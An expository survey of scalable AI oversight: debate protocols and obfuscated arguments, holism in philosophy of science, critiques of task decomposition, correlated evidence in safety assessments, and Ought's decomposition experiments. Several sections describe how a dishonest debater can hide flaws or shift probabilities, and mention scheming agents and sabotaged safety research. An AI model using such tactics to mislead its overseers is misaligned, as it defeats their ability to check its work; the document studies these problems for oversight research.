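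An obfuscated argument need not involve any entanglement. A person could judge each of the 1,024 assertions correctly if its truth were known, and the rule for combining them is sound. Debate saves work by inferring that the unexamined parts must be fine because Bob attacked a different one, and this inference fails. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if checking parts of it at random would reveal a flaw. The argument must therefore be either small or so robust that its conclusion would be wrong only if many parts were. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument, partly because an expert's justified confidence often rests on long experience that is hard to turn into steps a layperson could check. They expect the same difficulty in amplification, where a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer.

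### Writing the whole argument out

One way to avoid the problem is to write out the whole argument instead of splitting it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that this needs very little human time. Alice writes out every step, including a prediction of how a person would answer each question of judgement. Bob reads the argument and points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This resembles the table of small windows from the last section, with human judgements allowed as steps and Bob choosing the window.

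Obfuscation fails here because every step is small enough for a person to judge. Bob can predict the human answer at each step, and reading the argument takes roughly as much work as writing it. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have legal drafting in mind, where every passage has to be right and a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

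People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random, with fixed probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out, predicting that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, many raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

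When answers are random, Alice can cheat by small amounts. In an argument of 1,000 steps, she could shift every probability by a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect with any reasonable number of raters, and the shifts could add up to a completely different conclusion. The theorem therefore requires that if every answer's probability moves by at most δ, the conclusion's probability moves by at most K times δ. The number of human judgements then grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Taken literally, the constants in the published protocol imply millions of answers from raters even when K is 1, although researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in proofs of this kind.

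The length of the written argument is a bigger problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay from 2024, points out that an AI system may reach an answer quickly through shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people could judge step by step would be far too long to write. If the system takes 1,000 steps and each needs another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. Splitting it again, so that Bob picks one of the system's own steps and Alice explains only that one, would reduce the total to 2,000. It would also let Alice once more choose steps whose truth neither debater knows.

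### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, still use splitting but give Bob an easier job. The work first appeared in 2025, and a July 2026 version corrects an error in its main theorem. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. At the last subclaim, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice's reward increases with the size of Bob's error, but only if she named the direction of the error correctly.

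Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice has to pick one, and it will usually be true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice splits that subclaim in the same way, Bob's error at the next level is about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though Bob never had to find the flaw.

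As a result, some true arguments also lose. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, Alice knows it, and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can deny the conclusion by saying that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He again gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, so Alice can again expose an error of only ten points. The payoffs look the same as in the obfuscated case, so the protocol has to accept or reject both arguments, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject them.

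To win with a true claim, Alice therefore needs a stable split. A split is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε can change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In the example with ten subclaims, a 10% error on each subclaim is enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 10. If a conclusion needs only a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4, and Bob must be off by about 25 percentage points on at least one study to deny the conclusion. Alice needs to find only one stable split. Stability affects how many true claims can win, but it is not needed to keep false claims from winning, because a dishonest Alice gains little even from unstable splits.

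The earlier definition measured these small changes with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to the others. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true taken by itself. In the example with ten subclaims, each of the dishonest Bob's marginal estimates is off by only ten points. But given that the first nine subclaims are true, his estimates imply that the tenth is certainly false, the largest possible error. Alice debates only one subclaim at each level, and at its marginal probability, so this conditional error never comes up. The corrected definition therefore has to cover errors that are small individually but arranged so that one of them always occurs.

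The theorem has other limits. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in the honest argument. Each extra subclaim in a split multiplies Bob's workload by eight, so ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, and splits have to stay small. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it builds that strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents on games of this type, and the agents settled into degenerate strategies, such as exploiting weaknesses in the estimator.

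### How many checks an argument needs

Li and colleagues later replaced the probabilities with random checks. In their running example, an AI agent has done a social science project that relies on a statistical assumption. The judge would accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on it were sound and supported it. Suppose there are 99 published papers on it, so a majority is 50, and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob does not need to know which ones. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, the chance of finding an error is at least 17 in 66, or about 1 in 4.

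If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim of support is enough to overturn the majority. Checking one paper at random would find it 1 time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure.

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Number that must be false if there is no majority | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | about 2 |
| 66 | 17 | about 4 |
| 55 | 6 | about 9 |
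| 50 | 1 | 50 |

The last column shows the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which extends the same idea to any recombination rule. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight across all subclaims. With 66 papers, any set that overturns the majority includes at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. This number equals the stability of the split in prover-estimator debate.

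Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. The proof that this works is short. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of Alice's wrong answers would reverse it, so the wrong answers together weigh at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore lands on a wrong answer with a chance of at least 1/ρ. The debate continues with that subclaim, which Alice splits in turn, and over d levels the chance of following an error all the way to the bottom is at least

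1 / ρᵈ

The debaters agree on a limit for ρ in advance, and Alice loses immediately if a split exceeds it. Bob can tell from the argument's structure whether this has happened, without knowing whether any subclaim is true. An honest Alice will then always win with a true claim that has a sufficiently robust argument, and enough repetitions will expose any false claim. This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question separately and Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's. But it covers the same range of arguments. If the literature is split 50 to 49, Alice cannot use it, even though the claim about the majority is true.

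The cost rises steeply with depth. Suppose that whether a paper is sound depends on a majority of 99 findings, and each finding on a majority of 99 questions that a person can answer. The tree then has three levels and 970,299 bottom questions. If every majority is as clear as 66 out of 99, one run of the debate catches a lie at least about 1 time in 4³, or 64, and 200 runs would catch it about 96% of the time. If every majority is as narrow as 50 out of 99, the chance is 1 in 50³, or 125,000, and the same confidence takes about 390,000 runs. (These figures treat the papers as separate pieces of evidence, but *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* notes that a shared blind spot can make them all fail together while each looks sound alone.)

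Arguments that need every one of their steps are among the most sensitive. If a proof has 1,024 steps, a single wrong one can invalidate it, so ρ is 1,024. Halving the proof repeatedly doesn't help, because each of the ten halvings has a sensitivity of 2, and these multiply to 2¹⁰, which is also 1,024. The machine from the last section that is safe only when an odd number of its 100 switches are on has a sensitivity of 100, since a mistake about any one switch reverses the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical claims might go to a proof checker such as Lean, leaving debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain findings. The battery factory would fit neither group well, because its plan is acceptable only if many separate requirements all hold, and most of them are not mathematical.

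Li and colleagues also proved that no other set of rules can do much better. Suppose every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the bottom questions are all different. Reaching the right verdict with a probability of at least 90%, whether the claim is true or false, then requires asking at least 0.8 × ρᵈ of these questions. For the three-level tree, this is 52 questions if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 50. The limit applies even if an honest Bob and the judge work together, see the whole tree and can question Alice as much as they like. Someone who asks fewer questions will usually miss every question in some set that decides the conclusion. Reversing the answers to that set would reverse the conclusion, but the questioner would usually see the same answers as before.

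The proof treats human judgement as a black box. When the judge is a known algorithm, other mathematical methods can check very large computations with far less work, but they need access to how the algorithm works. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods could be used with people, since one would essentially have to "read the code" of human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores what a single AI system could prove to a judge without an opponent. One of its methods requires a conclusion that survives errors in a small share of the judge's answers, which is a special case of low sensitivity. Another assumes that the judge's answers follow a simple algebraic formula. The lower bound does not apply under this assumption, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to fit such a formula.

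### The judge's effort and the search for the flaw

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) can seem to contradict all this. It counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read, called the debate query complexity, and proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, in a computation of a million simple logical operations, Alice writes down the result of each, and Bob points to one that is wrong. Identifying that operation takes about 20 bits, and the judge then reads three more bits for its two inputs and its result. The total is about 23 bits, or about 33 for a billion operations.

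The judge can't read much less than this. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits per debate so that each input bit can be reached in some debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only what the judge reads, and their debaters are all-powerful, so Bob finds the faulty operation without any work. Li and colleagues also count the questions Bob has to work through to find a flaw. Bob needs very few bits to point out a flaw once he knows where it is, but obfuscated arguments are hard because he doesn't know where to look.

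Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would reduce the human judgements in the same tree to one, if Bob first goes through all of it. With three levels, Bob would have to predict the human answer to 970,299 questions, which an AI system might manage. With ten levels, the tree has about 9 × 10¹⁹ bottom questions, too many for Bob to go through. Random checks would still be practical with ten levels if the majorities were clear, since 4¹⁰ is about a million, but not if they were narrow, since 50¹⁰ is about 10¹⁷.

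## Arguments that knowledge must be judged as a whole, and the replies

The theory of debate assumes that a person can judge a small question correctly from its text alone. Some philosophers deny that anyone can judge a claim about the world this way, because every test of one claim also relies on others. This view is called confirmation holism, and its strongest form would rule out reliable local checks.

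### What a failed prediction proves

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem used examples from optics to argue that knowledge must be judged as a whole. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850, Léon Foucault measured the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Duhem disagreed with François Arago, who had proposed the experiment and seems to have thought that such a result would conclusively refute the idea that light consists of projectiles. Duhem argued that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, so a physicist could change those assumptions and keep the projectiles.

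In general, a prediction O follows from a hypothesis H only together with a set of background assumptions:

H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ → O

Someone who sees O fail learns that at least one of the claims on the left is false, but not which one. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in much the same position. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel by itself. Oversight by splitting a task requires reviewers to be able to check each part by itself, as the watchmaker does.

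A reviewer who blames the obvious part for an error could be badly wrong. As Verhaegh recounts in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, both Uranus and Mercury strayed from the orbits that astronomers had calculated with Newton's law of gravity. Uranus strayed because of a planet missing from the calculations, and the search for it led to Neptune. The law itself was at fault in Mercury's case, and Einstein's theory of relativity explained the orbit. Astronomers could not have told from the form of the two problems that they needed opposite solutions.

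The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the argument from physics to everything people believe. Statements about the world, he wrote, face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". People can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, in an extreme case by saying that they were hallucinating. They might also have to give up any one of their beliefs. Quine's example was a proposal to revise a basic law of logic to make quantum mechanics simpler.

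### Why people can still check claims one at a time

Quine still thought that people have a natural tendency to disturb their whole system of beliefs as little as possible when they revise it. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and finds none will change their mind about the street and leave physics alone. Duhem likewise wrote that the parts of physics all depend on one another, but "some more so than others". This is close to Simon's picture of a building whose rooms exchange a little heat, where someone considering one room can ignore the others for a while.

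Quine later called his original statement of holism "needlessly strong" and said that modest chunks of theory are enough to make a prediction. Verhaegh argues that this was a change of emphasis, and that Quine still believed the strong version but considered it an "uninteresting legalism". Adolf Grünbaum had objected that people can be sure of rescuing a hypothesis only if they can change what its words mean. For example, they could keep saying that buttermilk is highly poisonous if they used "buttermilk" to mean arsenic. Quine replied in a 1962 letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was probably trivial. A thesis this weak applies equally to successful and failed checks, so it can't help anyone predict which tasks will split badly.

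The philosopher Elliott Sober gave an everyday example of a result that bears on only one of the beliefs involved. A woman who takes a pregnancy test relies on assumptions about how the test works, but the result gives her no reason to change her mind about how reliable the test is. She would need a different experiment to find that out. Verhaegh answers on Quine's behalf that logic alone still allows her to blame the test. That is true, but a reviewer needs only a good reason to suspect one part more than the others, not logical certainty.

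A reviewer can reasonably blame one claim for a failed prediction when that claim was much more doubtful than the others to begin with. Suppose a prediction rests on a new hypothesis with a 50% chance of being true and on nine independent background assumptions, each 99% likely, and that it fails whenever any of the ten is false. If it fails, the chance that the hypothesis is false rises from 50% to 92%, while the chance that any particular background assumption is false rises only from 1% to about 1.8%, so the reviewer can reasonably blame the hypothesis. But if all ten claims start out 90% likely, a failure raises the chance that any particular one is false only from 10% to about 15%, and the reviewer can hardly tell which of them are false.

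Holism therefore matters most in young fields, where much of the background is as doubtful as the claim under review. Duhem made a related distinction between experiments that apply accepted theories and experiments that test them, and he saw this logical difficulty only in the tests. An electrician who measures a battery's voltage before connecting a bulb is applying accepted theories. The ventilation engineer in the battery factory is mostly doing the same, but a reviewer of research on a new kind of AI system often has to doubt the measuring methods as well as the result.

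### When anything may turn out to matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used holism to argue about how the mind is built. His 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind* describes mental modules, which use only their own inputs and the information they store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) gives the standard example of two equal lines with arrowheads that point inwards on one line and outwards on the other. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system can't use what the person knows. A module is rather like a reviewer with a small, fixed interface.

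Fodor thought that perception and language work like this but that forming beliefs does not. He argued by analogy with science, where support for a theory has two properties that no module could handle. Support is "isotropic", meaning that anything a scientist knows might bear on anything else. As he put it, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only people could think of the connection. Support is also "Quinean", meaning that it depends on features of the whole system of beliefs, such as its simplicity.

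The encyclopedia gives a link between solar physics and evolution as an example of isotropy. In the 19th century, physicists calculated that the sun was too young for natural selection to have produced the species alive today. They were wrong because nobody yet knew that nuclear fusion powers the sun. Biologists needed only one number from physics, the sun's age, so the interface could be tiny, and isotropy does not require every reviewer to know everything. But whoever writes a reviewer's instructions has to realise that the sun's age is relevant to the theory of evolution.

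Two replies to Fodor suggest a partial remedy. The philosopher Richard Samuels points out that a system can have access to all of a store of information without searching all of it. Peter Carruthers proposes a looser kind of module, which can draw on some outside information but not all. In an oversight scheme, this would mean letting reviewers look things up and ask about other parts of the task, as Ought's pointers to long documents do. Reviewers could then fill in missing context themselves, as long as something made them suspect it was missing.

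Being able to look things up helps less with the Quinean property, because a reviewer can't find a theory's simplicity in any one part of it. Duhem describes how Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light by adding one correction after another, while Augustin-Jean Fresnel kept producing new experiments in favour of waves. A reviewer who saw only one correction might well have found it reasonable, because the theory's weakness was that it needed so many. Biot gave up after Foucault's experiment, although logic did not compel him to. Duhem credited this to "good sense", which he considered vague, unevenly distributed and easily distorted by vanity. A scheme that splits the review of a theory still needs someone to judge the whole theory in this way.

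### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Fodor and Duhem discussed claims that had already been put into words. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he thought that the hunches and informed guesses that guide research can't always be stated as propositions. Such tacit knowledge is a problem for oversight schemes that pass only text between the parts of a task, because allowing longer messages wouldn't help a person who can't put what they know into words.

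But people can still use tacit knowledge to judge a part. Bowkis and colleagues observe that people easily agree on whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify what makes the answer right. Likewise, an experienced engineer might correctly reject an airflow plan without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Tacit knowledge is a bigger problem when a scheme breaks the engineer's judgement into steps for laypeople, or when the person combining the answers must decide how much weight to give an unexplained objection. Polanyi's argument is therefore a stronger objection to very fine splitting than to dividing a plan among specialists.

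### Human organisations as evidence

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against using problem factorization, another name for decomposition, as the basis for aligning AI. He said people already have plenty of evidence on whether splitting works. He called his piece a rant and a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, but it set off one of the most detailed exchanges on the subject. Taken to its limit, amplification resembles a bureaucracy with infinitely many workers. If the workers imitate people, Wentworth reasoned, the best guide to their performance is how human organisations perform. These organisations provide far more evidence than any experiment could, at much lower cost.

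Wentworth thought this evidence was mostly discouraging. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law, but he expected an owner who was also trained in law to write a much better contract than the two together. He had seen the same thing with product designers and programmers, and with mortgage sellers and their customers. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries but still have no general solution.

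Wentworth accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he was more hopeful about mathematics. But a method for aligning AI has to split whatever problems it meets, then split the resulting subproblems, and he argued that a single one that people can't split is enough to ruin the result. If the work involves 1,000 essential subproblems and failures are independent, each would need a 99.93% chance of splitting properly for the whole to have a 50% chance of success. However, an unsplittable subproblem is fatal only if it is also too large for one person to judge as a whole.

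An engineer who joined the discussion wrote that ten people can design a better device than one, but that in his experience they had to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding largely overlapped. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which no one who knew only about lasers would have found. He expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

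Several commenters thought Wentworth was blaming task-splitting for organisational failings that had other causes. The computer scientist Wei Dai noted that in economic theories, market inefficiencies come from people's conflicting interests, which copies of one helpful assistant would not have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that each person could do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on.

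The example also counts against Wentworth's pessimism. The housemates' problem looked hard to split up until someone found a number that summarised everything the others needed to know, after which each person could decide alone. Good interfaces do exist, though they may be hard to find. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that AI systems would have an advantage here, because developers can give an elaborate way of cooperating to every copy of a model at once, whereas an organisation has to train each employee separately. Wentworth agreed, but said that if the method depended on this advantage, its supporters should put it at the centre of their proposals and test it on people straight away.

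Shah's other main reply was that trials with a few dozen people may be too small to reveal much. If each assistant can ask two subquestions and developers repeat the training for 100 rounds, the final model approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ assistants, or about 10³⁰, which is far larger than any human organisation. Shah had expected one such trial, in which programmers worked on a problem in relay, to go badly. Another defender of the approach did not expect small groups to solve hard textbook exercises, and said that Ought had picked tasks on which success would be informative but had not meant failure to count as a refutation.

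Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any proposal by saying that everything might change at some enormous size. He also worried about which messages would reach the top of a very large tree. If assistants pass on whatever they find most persuasive, a false but compelling argument can reach the top even though everyone is trying to help, and a larger tree produces more such arguments. Shah agreed that size is an advantage only if each larger team does at least slightly better than a smaller one, the same condition around which Christiano and colleagues had built their scheme. Shah thought that small teams of people meet this condition relative to individuals, but the exchange contained no evidence that it still holds at sizes up to 10³⁰.

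More assistants can help when there is too much work for one person, such as an argument too long to write out alone, but it is less clear how they would help with a connection that nobody has noticed. Wentworth's examples also concern producing something, which may be harder than checking it. The business owner who could not draft a contract can ask the lawyer what happens if a delivery is late and judge whether the answer is acceptable, but the owner still has to think of asking about late deliveries.

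### Evidence that goes wrong together

Bowkis and colleagues consider a task that would be hard to divide even if every assistant were honest and every worker competent. In their scenario, a developer has AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. If the assessment is favourable, the new agents go into use and study the generation after them. Each round ends with a probability that the next agent is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues assume the current agents are not sabotaging the research, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

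One reason is that some pieces still require disputed judgement. Researchers can't safely find out whether a powerful agent would cause a disaster by letting it try, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or smaller models deliberately made to misbehave. Someone has to decide how much an experiment on such a model reveals about the powerful agent. Experts disagree on questions like this, and even when they agree, they may be wrong. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light waves travel through an invisible medium, the aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Physicists could correct that mistake by testing the idea again, but a developer that wrongly approves a dangerous agent may discover the error only after the agent has done serious harm.

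AIs that do research might also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent studying a model could name a file "scheming_test" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later work might rest on concepts that no person understands. These problems would make local checks less reliable.

Combining the findings of many papers is harder than judging each one. Even if reviewers judge every paper correctly, including how uncertain it is, they can reach the wrong conclusion by treating related papers as independent. The papers may share errors because they come from agents with the same weights and training data, go through reviewers with the same biases and rely on the same methods. They can also become unreliable all at once, for example if they assumed that agents can't manipulate their own training and a new agent learned to do so.

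Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this with ten papers that share one theory of how models behave, and a simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each paper, taken alone, doubles those odds. If the papers are independent, the developer multiplies the odds by two for each paper:

1 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 0.1%. But if all ten papers rest on the same assumption and would all have come out the same way because of it, the last nine add nothing to the first. The odds that the model is safe are then only 2 to 1, and the chance of danger is 33%. In both cases, each paper's claim that its own result doubles the odds is correct, so someone checking the papers one at a time can't tell the two cases apart.

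Usually the developer won't know which case applies. Suppose each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is dangerous, and all ten are favourable. The probability that the developer should then assign to the model being dangerous depends heavily on how likely they thought it was, before seeing the results, that the papers shared an assumption in this way.

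| Initial chance that all ten papers share one assumption | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 100% | 33% |

Even a 1% suspicion that the papers share an assumption makes the danger about 35 times as large, because perfect agreement is itself a sign of a shared assumption. Ten independent papers on a safe model would all be favourable only about 11% of the time, but ten papers whose results all depend on the same assumption would all be favourable 80% of the time. A developer who started with a 10% suspicion should be 55% sure of a shared assumption after seeing ten favourable papers. More papers would not help much, because further agreement would mainly strengthen the suspicion.

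Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight schemes have no good way to make this correction. Each subtask in a safety assessment produces a probability, and whoever combines these probabilities needs to know how they are all related. The developer could keep the relationships simple by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent that chose those papers. The developer could also train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but someone would still need to be able to grade the harder tasks to check whether it did.

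Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineers who assess the safety of other systems, some of whom use Bayesian belief networks. These diagrams record which pieces of evidence depend on which, and how strongly. A developer could use one to count a shared assumption once instead of ten times, but only if someone had noticed the assumption. The paper also proposes testing directly whether AI agents can forecast sets of related events, and trying out new oversight schemes on questions that experts can answer but the human judges cannot, so that researchers can compare the results with correct answers.

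A more unusual proposal is to have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could examine properly. A second agent would use only these studies to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the first would be scored on how accurate the predictions were. People would then have far fewer results to combine. But if the original papers all made the same mistake, the first agent could get a perfect score by repeating it in the new studies.

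Finally, Bowkis and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review, including errors that reviewers can see only by comparing several papers. The exercises could not test whether review catches a mistaken assumption that both teams share, because no one would think to plant it.

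## Experiments in which people worked on parts of a task

Wentworth and Shah disagreed about how much anyone can learn by splitting a problem among a few dozen people. Researchers have tried it with programmers, volunteers from AI laboratories and online workers paid a few cents a task. Success seems to have depended mostly on who chose the parts and how much of the rest of the problem each person could see.

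### Programming in relay

In late 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming puzzles in relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a shared document and a shared program, then handed both to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website that checks answers automatically. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The organisers estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone.

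The 103 programmers who took part started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent about 48 hours on them, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so many puzzles got no more time than a single person might have needed. In one of the failures, the answer was wrong by only 0.00000001.

The longest chain had far more time, with 41 players spending nearly seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The program had to keep track of which digits a number already contained, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as missing. The error was still there when the last player finished, and it is probably why the chain didn't get the right answer. It would have been easy to fix but was hard to find in ten minutes, because a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program to notice it.

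These players could read everything their predecessors had written, but they often had no time to take it in. One player described opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job that didn't require understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

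The organisers warned that they had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. They concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. Ought noted that people usually needed several attempts before they learned to prepare the work for the next player instead of pushing ahead themselves. Some players could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions.

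### Splitting questions into trees

Around the same time, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which each participant saw only part of the task. Each session had seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations, who mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. The software showed each person one question, usually for 90 seconds, and the person could answer it or pass subquestions to others. A reading question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few. Ought described the method as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and was confident that the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice.

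In 2019, Ought began splitting up the work of checking answers instead of the work of solving tasks, partly because the trees for solving a task had grown so large. In the new experiments, described in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a judge had to decide which of two answers about a music review was honest but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. The judge could ask up to six questions of two experts who had read the whole review, but one of the experts was trying to deceive the judge. Each question produced two rival answers, and another judge then chose between them in the same way.

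These trees also grew too large. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the others, which made the method much more like debate. At that point Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer.

Ought had also expected players to discover good ways of splitting questions just by trying to win. But many of their strategies suited only music reviews or the rules of this game. Ought concluded that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem full-time. This is a difficulty for amplification, in which the person answering a question is supposed to work out how to split it.

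### Judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) then tested much smaller trees, with about four steps each. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim using several subclaims, which were supported by quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

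Other participants judged single steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. One might judge how likely a subclaim was, given its quotations, and another how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did. Ought also tested each claim with quotations but no subclaims, and with no evidence at all. For each version, it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping false ones below a fifth of all accepted claims.

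| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, and choosing the settings after seeing the data raised accuracy to 55% even in the version without evidence. Judges with evidence did somewhat better than that. Adding subclaims changed the result by only one or two claims, even though some judges of that version had more text to read. The results also depended heavily on the settings, because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. For the longest arguments, three choices of settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

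The mistakes are more informative than the totals. Under one middling setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases the judges had failed to notice that some evidence was missing. Ought describes a common pattern with two probabilities, in which S is a false claim, q a short quotation and t the full review:

P(S | q) > 0.6

P(S | q, t) < 0.1

Someone who sees only the quotation can reasonably think the claim is likely, even though anyone who has read the review knows that it is almost certainly false. For example, one claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom had graduated from college. The opposing expert had 200 characters to correct this impression. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the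 relevant context was spread through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Another false claim passed because of how its subclaims were combined. The claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. However, the reviewer was excited that the film's artistic treatment of history was spreading. The judge of the last step could have noticed the gap, but the opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation stated the flaw.

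Twelve true claims failed under the same setting, half of them because the evidence was indirect. One review had a paragraph describing the humiliations a film's main character suffers, in a way that made the film sound good. No single sentence said much about the film's quality, so a judge who saw only a few short quotations would have missed praise that was clear from the whole paragraph.

The study may overstate how well splitting works, because Ought's staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited arguments of this shape. The study also had no group of ordinary judges who read the full review, so it can't show how much accuracy people lost by seeing only one step.

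### Hiring strangers to do parts of a larger job

In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a system called CrowdForge to split jobs among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market where people typically earn a few cents for a short task. For an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, others each found a fact for one heading, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. The system then simply placed the paragraphs one after another.

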